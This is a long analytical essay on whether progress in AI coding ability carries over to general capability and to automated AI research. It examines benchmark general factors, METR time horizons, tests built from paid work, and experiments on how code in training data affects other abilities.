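Erdil told Patel that people who expect rapid automation tend to have too simple an idea of what a job is. They hear that travel agents book flights and conclude that an AI system that books flights could replace them, but booking takes only a small part of an agent's time. Patel answered that the rest of a person's computer work consists of similar small tasks. Erdil compared this to saying that everything people do consists of moving parts of their bodies, which is true but leaves out the difficulty of coordinating the movements.

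He gave the example of an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude played *Pokémon Red*. A player lost in the game's Mount Moon caves could have asked Claude for help and received a decent answer, but Claude itself got stuck there for 48 hours. It had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it to its own play.

A simple calculation shows why a single strength has limited value in such work. Suppose a project has ten stages, each of which requires a different ability, and the project fails if any stage fails. An AI system that succeeds at each stage 90% of the time completes the whole project only 35% of the time. If developers make it perfect at one stage, the chance of success becomes

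$$1 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

and further improvement at that stage adds nothing. To finish nine projects out of ten, the system would need to succeed about 99% of the time at every stage. (Real projects are more forgiving, because people notice mistakes and go back to fix them, but noticing mistakes is also an ability that the system needs.)

Programming might be an exception because, unlike skill at chess, it can be used to build tools that make up for other weaknesses. A system that struggles to click through a website can write a script to collect the same information, and one that gets lost in a maze can write a program to solve it, as Astra did.

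The substitution works only if someone can say precisely what the program should do, and for much work, even in software, no one can. Erdil and colleagues mention customers who give open-ended instructions because they don't know exactly what they want. Engineers also have to judge whether code will be easy to maintain, and to avoid early decisions that they can't reverse. A system that writes excellent code could still do all of this badly. So coding can probably make up for some of the abilities a system lacks, but some of the hardest to replace would still be missing.

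None of this counts against the argument from research acceleration, because a coding system that is useless at handling customers could still help researchers build a model that is good at it.

### What research jobs require

Erdil and Barnett argue that research looks easier to automate than it is because people think of it as mostly abstract reasoning. To check, they took the 14 tasks that O*NET, a survey of American occupations, lists for medical scientists and judged whether each needed only linguistic, logical or mathematical ability, which they define to include coding.

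They judged that six of the 14 did. These were standardising drug doses and procedures, teaching, writing articles, applying for grants, conferring with health officials, and advising doctors and other researchers. The other eight included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, operating electron microscopes, and planning and directing studies of disease. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the six.

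Weighting the tasks by their O*NET importance scores barely changes the result, with the six reasoning tasks making up 40% of the total instead of 43%. But the result does depend on how Erdil and Barnett classified the tasks. They describe their judgements as guesses, and some are debatable. For example, they counted teaching medical students as pure reasoning, but not planning a study. Reclassifying two of the planning and research tasks as reasoning would put reasoning in the majority.

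Erdil and Barnett then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complicated computer work, and those that need someone physically present. They concluded that much of research involves physical work and a high degree of independence. To replace researchers completely, an AI system would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with human teams, keep complex projects on course for a long time and carry out physical experiments. Erdil and Barnett think AI will automate a large share of more routine jobs before any system can do all this.

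AI research is the obvious exception, because it requires no wet laboratory and its experiments run on computers that an AI system can also use. There are other reasons to think it might be easier to automate than most work. A failed experiment usually wastes only computing time, and one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to avoid mistakes every time. AI researchers need no licence, and their employers understand the job, pay a great deal for it, and have detailed records of how their own staff do it.

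Erdil replied that real research is messy and involves many details that people overlook when they imagine the job as writing code and thinking about results. He concluded that AI research should not be much easier to automate than remote work in general. This claim is more modest than the one about medical scientists, because it leaves out laboratory work and compares AI researchers with other people who work at computers. But it would be enough to support the broad view. Erdil uses an estimate that jobs that can be done from home account for 46% of American wages, so if he is right, AI systems would become able to do a very wide range of other work at about the same time as AI research.

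Drexler accepts that competence consists of many separate abilities but comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about research. He divides AI development into tasks such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and searching for better network designs. He argues that these tasks are loosely connected and that none requires universal competence. Specialised systems could therefore take them over one at a time while people continued to supply the most important ideas. As AI took over more tasks, each round of improvement would take less time. Drexler calls this path, which requires no general system at the start, the most direct one to an intelligence explosion.

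The disagreement is partly about what counts as automating research. If the goal is to replace a researcher completely, Erdil has the stronger case, because someone has to decide what to try next, notice when a result looks suspicious and keep the separate tasks working toward the same goal. If the goal is only to speed research up, specialised systems may be enough. How much they can speed it up depends partly on whether researchers run short of computing power, and a possible shortage is one of Erdil and Barnett's main reasons for doubting a dramatic acceleration. Erdil calls his arguments against such an acceleration "not very strong" and gave a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, AI software would improve ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in the supply of chips.

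### Does broad automation come first?

Even if research jobs require most of the abilities that other jobs require, AI might not automate the other jobs first. An AI company could teach its systems those abilities in the context of AI research alone, using thousands of examples from its own laboratories to train them to run long projects, work in teams and question surprising results. If skills carry over as poorly as Ng describes, the company might produce an automated researcher that could not run an insurance office.

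Erdil and Barnett's argument therefore depends on skills such as long-term planning being fairly general once a model has them. They hope that rich training environments will produce general agents. If so, these skills would be general, but progress would be less piecemeal than Ng thinks. It is hard to argue both that every field needs its own training and that a system able to do research could already do nearly everything else.

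AI adoption outside the software industry has been modest so far. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), a US Census Bureau survey found that 3.7% of businesses were using AI to produce goods and services in September 2023, and about 10% in late 2025. The share rose to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about use in any business function. By December 2026 it was about a quarter overall and above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

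The effects are smaller still. When the Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. Meanwhile, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

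This seems to be the reverse of what Erdil and Barnett predicted, since one part of AI research was almost completely automated while most businesses had yet to start using AI. But the comparison has two problems. The surveys measure what businesses have adopted, which can be far less than what AI systems can do. If an AI system capable of all office work came out tomorrow, next month's Census figures would look much the same. A hospital that wants to use AI for its billing has to choose a product, connect it to patient records, train its staff and decide who is responsible for errors. Anthropic, by contrast, builds the tool, employs people who understand it and can change its working methods within days.

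The surveys can also make automation look more advanced than it is, because a business counts as a user even if AI does very little of its work. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reported on 2,474 owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses. Of these, 64% used AI for written marketing and 55% for strategy, but only 15% for writing or fixing software, the least common use in the survey. This doesn't mean that AI is better at marketing than at coding, since a business such as a bakery needs plenty of advertising but very little new software.

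The other problem is that writing code is only part of AI research, or even of software engineering. Erdil and colleagues predicted in May 2025 that AI would soon write the vast majority of code without immediately eliminating most engineering jobs. Compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor, already write nearly all machine code, and engineers moved on to other work. Erdil and colleagues expected engineers to spend more time planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams. Software engineering might therefore be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" white-collar jobs that AI automates.

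Their prediction about code held up well, but their standard for full automation makes the conclusion almost true by definition. They count software engineering as fully automated only when AI can take on nearly every responsibility that a person could handle at a computer. A system that meets this standard can also do most other office jobs. An automated coder only has to do the coding part of the job, so it could arrive much earlier.

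AI systems are less capable outside software, so slow adoption can't explain the whole gap between coding and other work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. Researchers have tested them in simulated vending-machine businesses, and in a real café and shop where AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The review calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

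Progress on clean tasks has been faster than some forecasters expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI systems would succeed half the time on some software projects that would take a skilled person years or even decades. These projects require few new ideas, and their results are easy and inexpensive to check. The same post raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

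If that happens, the broad automation that Erdil and Barnett expect to come first will have very little time to spread. The share of American businesses using AI rose by about seven percentage points between late 2025 and December 2026. At that pace, about 40% would be using it at the end of 2028, many of them for little more than marketing. Erdil and Barnett's forecast that workers will first live through several waves of disruption would probably be wrong.

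The claim about ability could still be right, because the first system able to do AI research might also be able to do most other remote work, even if hardly anyone used it for that work yet. Adoption surveys can't show whether it could. Someone would have to give the system a few hundred ordinary remote jobs, without simplifying them, and count how many it could do.

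## Whether abilities rise together

Researchers have much better data on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) than on whole jobs. The same models do best on most benchmarks, so a model that beats another at programming will usually beat it at science questions and mathematics too. If a single underlying ability drives all these scores, anything that improves that ability, including practice at coding, will raise them all. But if developers raise each score separately, a lead in coding won't extend to other subjects unless it speeds up the work on those subjects.

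### Extracting a general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To look for one in AI, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Suppose four models have these scores:

| Model | Coding | Law | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 40 |
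| C | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 |

The usual method, principal component analysis, first puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every column here has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 22, so a score of 80 becomes +1.34 and a score of 20 becomes −1.34.

The method then looks for the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win.) For this table the best sum is

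$$g = 0.64\,z_{\text{coding}} + 0.54\,z_{\text{law}} + 0.54\,z_{\text{images}}$$

where each $z$ is a rescaled score. It gives A −2.3, B −0.3, C +0.8 and D +1.8. Each rescaled column has a variance of 1, so the table's total variance is 3. The variance of $g$ is about 2.35, so this one number accounts for 78% of the differences in the table.

The next step repeats the same search on the variation that $g$ doesn't explain. Here the second component is the law score minus the image score. It accounts for another 20% of the total variation and shows that C is unusually good with images.

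A general factor describes how models differ from each other, not how they compare with people. If every model's image score fell by 15 points, the weights and percentages would stay the same. So models can have a strong general factor even if they are all bad at the same thing, such as learning a job over six months.

### What the benchmark data show

Early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie language models' scores. In 2023, Ilić found one, while Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer analysed the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks and found strong positive correlations between the benchmarks.

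Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a similar analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly close together, from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science questions down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. Three programming benchmarks had weights of 0.29, 0.23 and 0.22, so coding does not stand out. But the weights can't show whether gains in one ability cause gains in the others.

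The second component was much smaller, and only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does simulated office work, and negative weights to tests of video, visual reasoning and advanced mathematics. The analyst could not make sense of this combination until a colleague pointed out that it described Anthropic's models. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest came from OpenAI, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise.

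Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI kept the models with at least eight scores and estimated their missing scores from the five most similar models. This probably makes the data look slightly more one-dimensional than they are, because the estimates follow patterns already in the data.

A simpler calculation by Epoch AI avoids that problem. It compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in another field nearly as well as it predicts its rank on a second coding test. Some of these comparisons use as few as five models.

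Pooling models from different years also inflates the correlations. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 10 on coding and 20 on law, while another scores 20 on coding and 10 on law. Two models from 2026 score 80 and 90 on coding, and 90 and 80 on law, respectively. In each year, the model with the higher coding score has the lower law score, yet the correlation across all four models is 0.96. Epoch AI warns of this effect, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Comparing models from the same date is more useful for studying the path to AGI, but far fewer scores are available.

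Benchmark scores also contain errors. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warned that noise of unknown size makes it hard to tell real differences in ability from quirks of the tests. Random noise would tend to weaken the correlations, so the true correlations could be stronger.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this common ranking to build a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines 41 benchmarks, although few models have taken all of them and models eventually reach the top score on the older ones. It does this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

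$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch AI notes that if the curve is steep, models will probably reach the top of the benchmark soon after they start to make progress on it.

Models tested on two benchmarks link them. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 50% on a new one. If both curves have a steepness of 1, the new benchmark is 2.2 points harder. A later model scores 90% on the new benchmark and is never tested on the old one. It must be 2.2 points more able than the first model, so its expected score on the old benchmark is about 99%. With enough such links, Epoch AI can compare models from different years that share no benchmarks.

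The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a ten-point gain at one end of the scale may not be as useful as a ten-point gain at the other. Anthropic tracks its models' progress with its own version of the index.

Epoch AI found that the index's single number predicts individual benchmark scores well, which is evidence for a single underlying ability. The index's existence alone is not evidence for one, because the index is built to produce one number. The finding covers only the kinds of test that people have turned into benchmarks, and few benchmarks measure work that takes months.

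### One ability or many budgets

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything.

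It is easy to see how the second world would produce the same data. Suppose that training on one field never helps with another, and that developers with larger budgets spend more on every field. A model's score in a field then depends on its developer's total budget, plus other influences that affect only that field, such as an unusually good set of legal documents. If these are independent, the correlation between any two fields is

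$$r = \frac{\text{variance due to budgets}}{\text{variance due to budgets} + \text{variance specific to one field}}$$

Even with no transfer between fields, $r$ is 2/3, or about 0.67, if budgets account for twice as much variance as field-specific influences. This is almost exactly the median correlation Epoch AI found between categories. The same formula applies in the deep world, where underlying ability takes the place of budgets.

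Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models became very good at that work but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. This should not have happened if there were only one ability to improve.

Developers' spending on specialised data and practice tasks for particular industries is stronger evidence that no single ability determines everything, because otherwise much of the money would be wasted. It is not conclusive, since data bought for one industry could also help with the others.

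Epoch AI suggests testing the explanations by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the choice.

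Developers could test this better because they know when they added data for each field. If a company trained heavily on accounting one quarter and added nothing new for chemistry, a rise in chemistry scores would suggest that the two skills have something in common. The company would also need to rule out other causes, such as a larger base model. Controlled experiments do this by training two copies of the same model on different data.

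In a deep world, practice at coding would improve everything, but so would practice at mathematics or a larger pretraining run. Coding would matter only if it were the cheapest way to raise the shared ability. In a contingent world, coding can get far ahead but transfers little, so the coding thesis has to rely on coding ability accelerating research. Epoch AI points out that progress can stay broad in such a world as long as investment keeps growing, with developers paying for every gain.

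### Time horizons in different fields

Benchmark percentages are hard to compare between fields, because 60% on a law test and 60% on a coding test may reflect very different levels of skill. METR's time horizons use human working time as a common unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task, and estimates its length from the attempts that succeed. An AI agent then attempts the task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's results on all the tasks, which one can write as

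$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the agent's time horizon and $b$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%. If $h$ is two hours and $b$ is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on half-hour tasks and 20% of the time on eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. It also averages very different results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third. The people METR pays are new to each project, so an employee who knows the code might need much less time.

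METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. On these, METR (2026) found that horizons had doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an essay from early that year, calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for newer models and predicted that it would lengthen in 2026 or 2027. It had not lengthened by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

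The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

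Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. If the same is true outside software, a field where AI can still do only short tasks could seem to be catching up with coding just because its next gains are easier to make.

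METR extended the measure to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and found similar exponential growth there, but from very different levels. In an early version of the comparison, horizons were roughly alike for software, competition mathematics, science questions and understanding video, but about 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

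A model's horizon depends on the kind of task as well as the field, so these differences do not divide simply between coding and everything else. Epoch AI noted that in 2025, AI systems succeeded at just over 40% of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes, yet the same systems could find facts in texts that would take most people days to read. Some of the shortest horizons were for tasks that any office worker can do.

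### Tests from paid work

Most of METR's tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, with complete instructions and results that a program can check. Other researchers have built tests from paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and property management. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. Other professionals compare the AI system's result with a person's, without knowing which is which.

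In the first results, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A program could not have graded most of these tasks, so such a large rise in six months is good evidence that progress was not limited to coding and mathematics. But each task comes with the files and instructions it needs, and the model rarely has to find out what the client wants or keep a project going for weeks.

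The Remote Labor Index, from the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, is much harder. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The average project took a person about 29 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best system passed 2.5% of the projects.

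In the same autumn, AI systems matched professionals nearly half the time on one test of paid work and almost never (2.5%) on another. This is partly because the tasks in the second test were longer, and partly because they involved images, sound and three-dimensional models, which a language model can't easily inspect. The 2.5% figure predates every 2026 model, so the gap may have changed since.

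More recent results also depend on the standard used. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the tasks in a demanding legal benchmark in March 2026, and that by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%, which is still only a modest score.

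### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, believe there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think most tests of progress toward automated AI research cover only verifiable tasks. In their first trial, AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, but expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

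METR's November results also show a gap between coding and judgement. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that require more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

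There is therefore good evidence that a gap exists, but whether it is growing depends on how it is measured. For example, a model might have a horizon of one hour in coding and 36 seconds in some messier kind of work, with both doubling every 3.6 months. After 18 months, its horizon would be 32 hours in coding and 19 minutes in the messier work. The difference would have grown from under an hour to more than 31 hours, but the coding horizon would still be 100 times as long, and the messier work would still be about two years behind.

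The delay matters most for the path to AGI because it determines how long the other abilities will take to reach coding's current level. To show that the delay is growing, researchers would need to measure the same open-ended work at several dates. Kapoor and colleagues have measured it once, in a trial they plan to repeat.

The commentator Ramez Naam comes closest to showing a widening gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. But this growth comparison covers only a few months and relies on an extrapolation, and employees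 may have given the models harder work as the models improved.

Most of the work behind those figures was also research and software, so the gap exists in the coding companies' own field. The first part of the coding thesis is therefore harder to meet than one would expect from the 27-hour horizon.

Todd disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues, arguing that people confuse models being worse at something with models improving slowly at it. One of Todd's examples is a Redwood Research benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models score each argument and are judged by how closely their scores match those of experts. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Another test measures research taste by how little computing power a model's experiments need to reach a result. Progress on that test sped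 up around the start of 2026.

Both tests turn judgement into something a program can check, by comparing scores with an expert's or by measuring computing power. That makes them easier to train for than real open-ended work, and a model could do well on them and still choose poor research questions. GDPval is less open to this objection because people grade the results. METR's test-design task is also less open to it. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 are rated "borderline above the bar" on that task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless METR set the bar below usefulness, but it is still an improvement within a year on a task with no answer key.

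On this evidence, open-ended abilities are rising along with the verifiable ones, though from a much lower level. Todd estimates that they are a couple of years behind. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, which would mean they are falling further behind. Kapoor and colleagues may be right about those abilities, but the wider claim needs more than one round of testing.

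A delay of about two years would allow an automated coder to arrive well before AGI, as the first part of the coding thesis requires. It would also limit what the lead could achieve. If the other abilities would have caught up two years later anyway, the second part holds only if faster coding saves at least one of those years, and companies would have to use it to build better models almost immediately.

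## Whether skill at coding transfers to other abilities

Practice at coding might close part of that gap by improving other abilities, even if it did not speed up AI research. At least two companies based their plans on this idea.

### Poolside and Reflection AI

Warner and Kant chose coding as the first major ability for Poolside's models because they see software engineering as "a proxy for general intelligence". They planned to train a model on millions of tasks in tens of thousands of real software projects. The model would first assist developers and later let anyone build software. Finally, they would extend the same abilities to all other fields.

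Proponents of the coding path argue that software work demands broad knowledge, planning and reasoning, and that code can be tested automatically. Only the first point is a reason to expect skill at coding to transfer, because automatic tests would make coding improve quickly even if nothing carried over to other abilities.

Reflection AI's *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a similar plan. The company wanted an autonomous system that could do most cognitive work on a computer. It planned to build a superintelligent coding system first and then use "this blueprint" for everything else, because it expected the breakthroughs behind autonomous coding, such as advanced reasoning and iterative self-improvement, to "extend naturally" to other computer work.

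The word "blueprint" leaves open what would carry over. The coding system might be able to do accounting with little extra training, which would be transfer. Or the company might have to repeat its method with thousands of accounting tasks, then thousands of legal ones, which would be task-by-task progress with coding first.

Poolside was still making coding models in mid-2026. Its *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) reports that the new model scored 40.4% on DeepSWE, a test of adding features to existing software, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, nearly 14 times as large, scored 9%. Laguna's lead on this test did not extend to Toolathlon Verified, which tests long tasks across many kinds of software tools. There it scored 49.7%, and the DeepSeek model scored 55.9%. This comparison is only a rough check on the founders' prediction, because the two models differ in much besides coding practice and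 Laguna did beat two other larger models on Toolathlon.

Reflection announced its first open model, Beam, in October 2026. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) considered it as a possible American answer to Chinese models, and *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) quoted the chief executive's argument that people can own intelligence only if it is open. Eleven days later the company released the model's weights and the recipes for its later training (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). Only controlled experiments, not launches like this one, can show whether practice at coding gave a model any of its other abilities.

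### Three effects that people call transfer

People use the word "transfer" for three effects that need separate evidence. Code in the pretraining data might make a model better at reasoning in general. Reinforcement learning on code or mathematics might make a model better at tasks outside those subjects. An agent might also do non-coding work by writing programs, such as a short script that reconciles two sets of accounts.

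An agent that writes a script for an accounting task is using its coding ability in a new area, but it need not understand accounting any better than before. An employer might not care whether the agent's other abilities have improved, but it matters for the path to AGI, because programs help only with the parts of a job that someone can program.

### Code in the pretraining data

Developers include code in pretraining even for models not mainly intended for programming. Code made up 4.5% of the data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pretrained 64 models to find out how code affects other abilities. The models had 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

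One of their small models was trained only on text. Another was trained first on an even mix of code and text, then mostly on text. The second model scored 8.2% higher on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.1% higher on world knowledge. These are relative gains, so a score of 50 on the reasoning tests would have risen to about 54.

Aryabumi and colleagues also trained six models from scratch on different proportions of code and found that too much code hurt performance. The model trained on 25% code did best at reasoning, scoring 3.4% higher than the text-only model. The model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the text-only model on reasoning and 86% lower on world knowledge, since its training data contained few facts about the world.

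*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance*, from 2024, compares models trained on different proportions of code and text, where each extra token of code replaces a token of text. It also covers models trained with extra code but the same amount of text. Code helped with reasoning tasks that have formal, structured answers, such as arithmetic, and hurt performance on purely linguistic tasks and world knowledge.

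A much larger experiment found that code could also harm reasoning. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled about 10 trillion tokens. They counted only standalone programs without comments or explanations as code, and put mixtures of code and prose in a separate category. They then trained models with and without the pure code, keeping the mixtures and the total number of tokens the same.

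The model with code was much better at programming but averaged 14.38% lower in mathematics. Its scores were no lower on primary-school word problems but 47% lower on olympiad problems. It also did about 2% worse on PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests of everyday reasoning. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) also reports declines on those two tests, along with small gains in social reasoning, in models with a billion parameters, though it compares only three proportions of code.

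Part of the loss in mathematics is to be expected from the experiment's design. If code takes up 20% of the training budget, removing it makes room for 25% more of everything else, including mathematics. The experiment therefore shows that pure code is a poor substitute for the other data, not that reading programs damages a model's mathematics. That result still counts against the expectation that code improves reasoning across the board.

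Zhao and colleagues suspect that mixtures of code and explanation produced many of the gains in earlier studies. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, counted markup languages such as HTML as code, although much of it is ordinary web text in a structured format. One of the Aryabumi group's results fits this explanation. When they replaced 15% of the code in a code-only model's training data with notebooks, discussion threads and similar material, the model's reasoning improved by 6.3% but its programming got worse.

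To find out what made code useful, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell code from other text and ran it over their mathematics data. It picked out long, indented derivations with explicit steps. They increased these passages' share of the mathematics data without increasing the total. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56%, while programming scores fell by about 1%. Writing that sets out its steps clearly seems to help with hard reasoning, and developers can include more of it without using more code.

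Developers can also add code at a later stage, when they refine a base model on example answers. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares four versions of each of 14 base models: unrefined, refined on code, refined on ordinary language, and refined on an equal mix of the two. One of the two versions refined with code scored highest on 64% of the natural-language tasks. This is weak evidence for transfer, because two of the three refined versions were trained on code. If refining always helped and code made no difference, one of those two would score highest about 67% of the time by chance.

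### Practice on code and mathematics

Poolside and Reflection were relying more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining data. The most encouraging experiment for them used mathematics, which programs can check just as they can check code. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were strong in mathematics and found that most of the models' gains did not carry over to other subjects. The gains carried over better in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

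A test of this used copies of Qwen3-14B, a base model with 14 billion parameters. One copy was trained to imitate a larger model's written-out reasoning on a set of mathematics problems. Another was trained on the same problems by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct final answers.

| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
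| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The model's programming score rose by 11 points without any practice at programming, so skill did transfer. Its medicine score rose by less than three points. The copy trained by imitation got much worse at following instructions, so how a model practises can matter as much as the subject.

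Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

For the reinforcement-learning copy, the reported index across the four tests of other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medicine) is about 80, which would suggest that four fifths of the improvement carried over. But almost 90% of that gain comes from the planning test, because its score started so low. Without that test, the index would be about 15. The imitating copy improved even more on planning, so the base model may just have needed practice at answering such questions.

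Qwen gained little in medicine, one of the fields that *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined more closely. The paper compared 18 open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained about 11 points on mathematics tests and 6 on programming tests, but lost 0.27 points on tests of medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

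The 18 models had different developers and training methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, with one copy given mathematics, one code and one other subjects. The copy trained on code got worse at the other subjects. Training on mathematics helped with code more reliably than training on code helped with mathematics.

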